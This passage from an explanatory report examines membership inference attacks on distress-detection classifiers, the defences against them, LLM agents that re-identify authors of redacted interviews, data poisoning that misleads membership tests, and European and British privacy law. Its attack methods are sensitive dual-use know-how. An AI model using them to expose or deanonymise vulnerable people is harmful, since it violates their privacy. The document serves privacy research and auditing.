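An epsilon of 10 or 20 guarantees almost no privacy, but it stopped the attacks in these experiments. Clipping gradients and adding a little noise apparently remove most of the memorisation that known attacks detect. A developer who chooses such a setting gets a practical defence and loses less accuracy than with a smaller epsilon, but gives up guaranteed protection against future attacks.

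Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, found more leakage when they fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight Pythia model and attacked it with RMIA. The table gives average AUCs for "familiar" text, which came from the same sources as the model's pre-training data, and "unfamiliar" text, which did not.

| | No privacy | Epsilon of 8 | Epsilon of 0.1 |
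|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, unfamiliar text | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Full fine-tuning, unfamiliar text | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| LoRA, familiar text | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Full fine-tuning, familiar text | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

They conclude that at the same epsilon, fine-tuning data leaks more when it resembles the pre-training data. But some figures in the last column are higher than the guarantee allows. By the definition above, if swapping one record for another can change probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε, the attack AUC cannot exceed e^ε / (1 + e^ε), apart from the tiny effect of δ. For an epsilon of 0.1 this limit is 0.525, or 0.55 if the guarantee covers adding or removing a record instead of swapping one. An AUC of 0.75 means either that the guarantee failed or that the test measured something other than membership. The two groups of texts may have differed, or the reference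 model may have been trained on the non-members, as in the experiments by Hughes and colleagues. This makes the comparison between familiar and unfamiliar text less certain.

Private fine-tuning also doesn't protect messages that were already in the pre-training data. If a developer pre-trains a language model on a public forum post, and a company later uses the same post to fine-tune the model as a distress classifier, epsilon limits only the leakage from fine-tuning.

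None of these studies tested a safety classifier, and Hughes and colleagues list differentially private training among the defences they did not try. The film reviews are the closest evidence, but they have equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so a distress detector with few positive examples may lose more accuracy.

### How weak tests flatter a defence

*MemGuard* reduced the accuracy of every attack its developers tried to about 50%, the same as random guessing. Song and Mittal later attacked the same defence with simple thresholds and were right 69.1% of the time on location data and 74.2% on hospital records. An attacker could have achieved almost exactly the same accuracy by guessing "member" whenever the classifier's label was right. *MemGuard* could not have stopped that attack because it never changes the label.

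Forough and Haddadi's tests have a related weakness. On a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, their noise reduced the accuracy of six attacks from 52–57% to about 50%, and the classifier lost only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. But one of the attacks guessed "member" whenever the highest probability exceeded 0.9, with or without the defence. If the defence lowers all the probabilities below 0.9, this attack gives the same answer for every example and is right exactly half the time, whereas a real attacker would lower the threshold. The attacker's shadow models also had no defence, so they were a poor match for the defended classifier.

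A defence can look effective even against a well-adapted attack if researchers report only an average. Aerni and colleagues trained 20,000 CIFAR-10 models on random halves of the data to measure the risk to each image separately. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified about 4% of members across the whole dataset, but it identified the most exposed image 99.9% of the time. The encouraging results for carefully regularised classifiers in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* are also dataset averages, so they do not rule out severe leaks for a few people.

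Training thousands of models is rarely practical, so Aerni and colleagues recommend canaries, which are examples planted in the training data to imitate the most exposed real ones. Using 500 mislabelled images as canaries and only 64 models, they closely matched the result for the most exposed image. The canaries must suit the defence. SELENA, for example, trains its final model on each example's predictions from models that had not seen that example. The attack on SELENA found only 13.8% of the mislabelled images, but 52.7% when each also had a duplicate that might be in the training set. Another defence trained its final model only on synthetic images, yet the attack still found 72.2% of the mislabelled images in the original data.

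Aerni and colleagues also compared DP-SGD, tuned for accuracy, with five such defences, which were designed specifically to preserve accuracy. DP-SGD leaked about a tenth as much as the best of the five and was slightly more accurate. It did so with so little noise that epsilon was in the thousands, which is too high for a meaningful privacy guarantee.

A developer could run this kind of test on a small safety classifier in a day. The quickest classifier in the study by Hughes and colleagues took eight minutes to train, so training 64 would take about eight and a half hours, though private training would take longer. Planting 50 mislabelled messages, each in a random half of the training runs, would give 1,600 non-member results, enough to measure a 1% false-positive rate. A test of output noise should let the attacker repeat and slightly alter each query. In a test of paraphrasing, the developer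 should reword the planted messages like any others, and the attacker should query several wordings. Comparing the results with those for a DP-SGD classifier of similar accuracy would show whether either defence is worth choosing over private training.

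## Who is exposed, and what the law makes of it

Suppose a woman tells a mental-health chatbot that she can't cope with her marriage, and her husband finds a copy of the conversation on a shared laptop. By attacking the company's distress classifier, he could also learn that the company kept the conversation and trained the classifier on it. By testing the text with each label, he may learn that an annotator marked it as a sign of risk. In a custody dispute, he could present that label as an expert's opinion of her mental state, even if it came from a crowd worker or a language model.

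An employer might have a message without knowing where its author wrote it. If the classifier's training data came only from one clinic's patients, correctly guessing that the message was in that data shows that its author was a patient there. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, 2026), Knolle, Menten and colleagues consider membership potentially harmless when a model's data came from the general population, but revealing when it came from people with one disease.

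A forum reader who tests a public post about depression learns that a developer used the post, but almost nothing new about its author. *Guidelines for sharing individual level patient data* suggests asking what a disclosure makes possible that was not possible before. The husband can now learn the label and that the company used the conversation, and the employer can learn that the author is a patient.

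The label adds the most information when the text is ambiguous, because a plain statement of suicidal intent is clear without an annotator's judgment. Boundary selection picks out many ambiguous texts, so the messages easiest to attack may also be those whose labels reveal the most.

### Putting a name to the text

The employer also has to work out who wrote the message, and language models have made this much cheaper. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined 125 interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published with some details removed. In 24 of them, the scientist mentioned published work. An AI agent with web search matched six of the 24 to specific publications, taking about four minutes and costing less than 50 cents per interview. A match to a paper with several authors only narrows the search, but some of the matches were theses, which have a single author.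 Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested a similar agent on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and asked the agent to identify the person. It named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile.

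These users were easier to find than most, because the researchers chose people who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. In a harder test, Lermen and colleagues tried to match posts by the same person across different film forums on Reddit. They found only 2.8% of the matches when they required 99% of their answers to be right.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people with public web pages, so they knew every correct answer. The five best set-ups identified 47% to 48% of the people. The researchers also found 43 convincing matches (3.4%) among all 1,250 real interviews in Anthropic's collection, but could not check them against known identities. The rate was probably higher for the synthetic set because the people in it had published more about themselves.

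Removing names gives limited protection. Wen and Li masked names of people, places, organisations and the like in a sample of interviews whose subjects the models could identify. At least one model still identified the subject in 85.3% of these interviews.

None of these studies tested conversations about distress. Someone describing a breakdown may say little about their publications but a lot about their job, town and family. People who know them may recognise them from those details without AI.

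All of these methods work from the text alone, so an attacker can name the author without querying the classifier. If the text is already sensitive, naming its author causes most of the harm, and the membership attack adds a link between the author and a particular service. If the attacker is right about the name 90% of the time and about membership 79% of the time, and the errors are independent, the attacker is right about both only about 71% of the time.

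Removing identifying details from the training data does not stop membership inference. *De-identification is not enough* reports an attack on a classifier that assigned standard diagnosis codes to hospital notes. The researchers trained the classifier on 8,066 de-identified notes, and the attack reached an AUC of 0.79. Cutting the notes to 1,500 tokens lowered the AUC only to 0.76 and made the classifier less accurate.

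### Patients whom the average hides

Knolle and colleagues measured how membership risk varies from person to person. They used seven clinical datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of skin images, eye scans, mammograms, heart recordings and emergency-department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. They then compared the models' confidence on each record when they had trained on it and when they had not:

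AUC for one record = Φ((μ_with − μ_without) / √(σ²_with + σ²_without))

μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the confidence on LiRA's logit scale, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Each patient's score is the highest AUC among their records, because identifying one record is enough to reveal that the patient took part.

Across whole datasets, the attack did little better than guessing, but in every dataset it succeeded almost every time for a few patients. Taking the highest score among a patient's records exaggerates the risk somewhat, but not nearly enough to explain this. With 200 models, a patient with 20 mammograms and no real leak would score about 0.58 by chance if the records were independent.

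Knolle and colleagues call an AUC of 0.95 or more "near-perfect", which is slightly generous. Suppose the two distributions have equal variance and a record is equally likely to be a member or not. If the record's AUC is 0.95, an attacker using the best threshold is right about 88% of the time, which is strong but not conclusive evidence.

Larger models exposed more people. On the skin images, no patient reached 0.95 with the smallest of the four models. The share rose to one in 10,000 with the next model, one in 1,000 with a larger design, and one in ten when that design was given higher-resolution images. The last model had also been pretrained on more than 14 million ordinary photographs, and it diagnosed much better than the smaller models.

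The researchers then looked at the most exposed 1% of records in four of the datasets. The table shows how much more common some groups were among these records than in the full dataset.

| Dataset | Group | Increase in share |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency-department records | Black patients | 31% |
| Emergency-department records | Patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes | 126% |
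| Emergency-department records | Patients with a cancer diagnosis | 18% |
| Mammograms | Findings that suggested cancer | 1,179% |
| Mammograms | Extremely dense breasts | 755% |

The researchers trained the mammogram models to predict breast density, without labels showing which scans had a possible tumour. Scans with a possible tumour still leaked more information, presumably because they looked unusual. Most of the overexposed groups made up less than a fifth of their dataset, but the correlation between group size and exposure was weak to moderate, so size explains only part of the pattern.

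The emergency-department models are the closest to a safety classifier because they predicted one of two labels, admitted or not admitted. Some patients remained exposed even when the attacker knew only basic facts such as age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. If safety classifiers behave similarly, the people most at risk may be those who write in a dialect or a second language, or who describe distress in terms that few others use. Nobody has tested this, and a company that does not record its users' language or ethnicity would find it hard to check.

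Knolle and colleagues also attacked two chest X-ray models published by other researchers, using a third published model as the only reference. The AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65. The attack is realistic, but the members and non-members came from different hospitals. A model may be more confident about any image from the hospital that supplied its training data, including images that were not in that data, so these AUCs may partly reflect differences between hospitals rather than membership in the training set.

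### When a model counts as anonymous

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about an identified or identifiable person, so it usually applies to collecting people's conversations and training a classifier on them. Whether it also applies to the finished classifier depends on what personal information others can obtain from the classifier.

The main guidance on this question is the European Data Protection Board's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data protection regulators, wrote it at the Irish regulator's request. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant: that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and that someone could obtain such data through queries,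 whether on purpose or by accident.

Regulators have to consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. They take into account the cost and time of an attack, the available technology and any extra information an attacker may have. For a membership attack, that information includes the text itself, which a partner may well have but a stranger probably won't. Regulators should also consider people who get access to the model without permission, so hiding the scores from ordinary users is not enough to rule out the risk.

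The opinion states that membership inference may be possible in realistic scenarios and includes it among the attacks a company might test. But it sets no AUC or true-positive rate above which a model stops being anonymous. A successful attack is best read as a reason to assess the risk thoroughly, because the opinion relies on older guidance that requires such an assessment whenever someone can single out individuals, or link or infer information about them.

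Passing a test does not settle the question either, because the EDPB treats success against known attacks as evidence of resistance to those attacks only. It also requires the likelihood to be insignificant "for any data subject", and an average over the training set cannot establish that. A company could report an AUC close to 0.5 even if a few people were exposed like the patients in the *Nature* study. Tests on the most exposed examples fit the EDPB's wording much better.

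The GDPR does not apply to a model that qualifies as anonymous, but it does apply to the data collection and training that produced the model. If a company cannot document its claim that a model is anonymous, a regulator may find that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

### Conversations that disclose illness

The GDPR prohibits processing health data unless one of a limited set of exceptions applies, such as explicit consent. The company also needs an ordinary legal basis for using personal data. A conversation in which someone describes their depression contains health data, and a label that marks them as suicidal is arguably health data too.

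The EDPB did not analyse these rules in its opinion, but it drew attention to a 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in a case brought by Meta. The court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when it collects them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Chat logs often mix the two, so a company could not avoid the rule by showing that most of its users' chats contained nothing sensitive.

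The judgment also limits an exception for data that people have clearly made public themselves. The company has to ask whether the person intended, "explicitly and by a clear affirmative action", to make the information available to the general public. A post does not qualify just because it can be read without logging in. Someone who posts under a pseudonym in a support forum may have meant to reach only other members, so a developer who trains on such posts cannot assume that the exception applies. An attack on those posts may point to an unlawful use of data even if it reveals nothing new about the people who wrote them.

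### French and British guidance

France's regulator, the CNIL, turned the opinion into a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). It lists warning signs that personal data may remain in a model, including rare or repeated training examples, many parameters for the amount of data, overfitting, fine-tuning on personal data, training without a guarantee such as differential privacy, and published attacks on similar models. The CNIL expects most companies that train on personal data to need attack tests, and recommends starting with easy attacks before trying harder ones.

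The CNIL gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from patients' location, medical history and habits. It considers a test necessary because some areas have few patients in the data. A distress classifier fine-tuned on users' conversations would show several of the warning signs, and the published attack comes from the experiments by Hughes and colleagues.

One of the CNIL's remedies is to find and remove rare or outlying examples. This is poorly suited to safety classifiers, because the boundary examples that Hughes and colleagues attacked did not stand out as outliers.

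The CNIL also allows a company to put a non-anonymous model inside a system that prevents extraction. If the protection is strong enough, use of the system may fall outside the GDPR, but the company must always test the system with attacks. A chatbot that reveals only whether its classifier intervened might qualify, but a published guard model could not, because anyone who downloads it can bypass the system.

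Companies may soon have better tools for these tests. The CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced a project with other French bodies to build software for auditing the privacy of AI models. The regulator also plans to clarify in 2026 how the GDPR applies to models that are not anonymous, according to Digital Watch's *French data protection authority sets out 2026 GDPR and AI guidance agenda*.

In Britain, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) treats attacks on models as a security issue. Its *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI?* tells organisations to assess the new risks AI creates and choose measures that fit them, since no single approach suits everyone. The ICO's *About this guidance* says that this is advice and not a binding code, though Mondaq reports that the ICO is working on a statutory code for AI.

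The ICO's general guidance on anonymisation is also risk-based. It describes identifiability as a spectrum, according to RPC's *ICO publishes new guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2025). The ICO's consultation on a separate draft about anonymising data for research ran until October 19, 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO launches consultation on draft guidance regarding anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026). British companies, like French ones, therefore have no numerical limit to work to.

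### Using an attack as proof

A person who suspects that a company trained on their conversation could run the attack themselves and take the result to court. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the result cannot prove this for large commercial models, because nobody can establish the attack's false-positive rate.

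In court, the relevant false positive rate is the probability that the attack would flag this text as training data if the company had not trained on it. To measure that rate, the claimant would have to train the model many times without the text and count how often the attack still flags it. But an outsider doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact training method, and retraining a large model costs too much.

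Testing the attack on other texts does not show how likely it is to make a false accusation about a particular message. Suppose that half of all training runs without the message "lol I'm so done with everything" produce a classifier that is very confident about it, while no run produces one that is confident about any of 1,000 comparison messages. The attack makes no false accusations about the comparison messages but has a 50% chance of making one about this message.

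The comparison texts may also differ from the disputed one, as messages written after the company finished training usually do. Unpublished drafts of a public text are a flawed comparison too, because the model may have been trained on many other texts that discuss the published version. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list. Even a model that was never trained on the books would assign that name a higher probability than the alternatives.

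In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They describe a scenario in which an auditor accuses a company in court and the company discredits the auditor by demonstrating these errors. Many people in despair write almost the same short message, so a positive result on one person's message may come from someone else's message in the training data.

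The argument is weaker for small safety classifiers, which an expert with the company's data could retrain in minutes. But a court that can order the company to hand over its data for retraining can also have someone search that data for the conversation.

### Planting a random phrase

Zhang and colleagues propose a sound alternative that requires preparation. The user picks a phrase at random from a large set and adds it to their text before the company collects it. Later, the user tests the text with every phrase in the set and ranks the phrases by how strongly the model's output suggests membership. If the phrase that the user really chose is among the top k, the user concludes that the company trained on the text. Then

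false-positive rate ≤ k / (number of phrases in the set)

If the company did not use the text, its model is independent of the random choice. Only k phrases can be in the top k, so with 1,000 phrases and k set to 10, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1%. The claimant does not need to know anything about the company's data or training method.

Such a test would often miss real uses of the text. A classifier that learns only labels may learn almost nothing from a meaningless phrase, and the company may delete the phrase while cleaning the data or never select the conversation for training. If the classifier returns only a verdict, most of the phrases will get the same result. The user would also need a record, made beforehand, showing that the phrase was chosen at random. The method cannot help someone whose conversation the company has already collected.

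The other two remedies that Zhang and colleagues describe are watermarks, which leave a statistical pattern in what a model writes, and extraction of long passages. Both need a model that generates text, so they don't help against a classifier that returns a score.

### Misleading the test on purpose

Someone can also manipulate the evidence from membership tests. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) planted texts in a model's training data to make the tests give wrong answers. To make a non-member text look like a member, they altered the words of a planted text until the model processed the two in much the same way, while keeping the texts themselves different.

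They fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on data that included ten planted texts for each non-member they wanted to disguise. When only exact copies counted as members, the AUC of an attack with a reference model fell from 0.625 to 0.022 on one dataset, meaning that non-members almost always looked more like members than the real members did. Under looser definitions that also count close variants of a training text as members, replacing a single text could hide a real member.

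Mangaokar and colleagues also prove that when planted texts closely imitate their targets, a test that works better on clean data is easier to manipulate into giving wrong answers. They suggest that a disgruntled author could use this to bring a false lawsuit against an honest developer. Their experiments used language models that predict text, so the numbers may not carry over to safety classifiers. An attacker would also have to get the planted texts past a company's selection and labelling.

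Random phrases are also open to manipulation. The bound on false accusations holds only if the model is independent of the user's choice of phrase, and a dishonest claimant who knows the phrase could break that independence by planting imitations of it where the developer is likely to collect them. An outsider who does not know the phrase could not do this.

Most people in Europe would find it simpler to use the GDPR's right of access and ask the company what data it holds about them than to run a membership inference attack. A company that has removed the names from its training data may answer that it can no longer find their messages. A regulator can then investigate and ask for the training records, which are much better evidence than the result of an attack.
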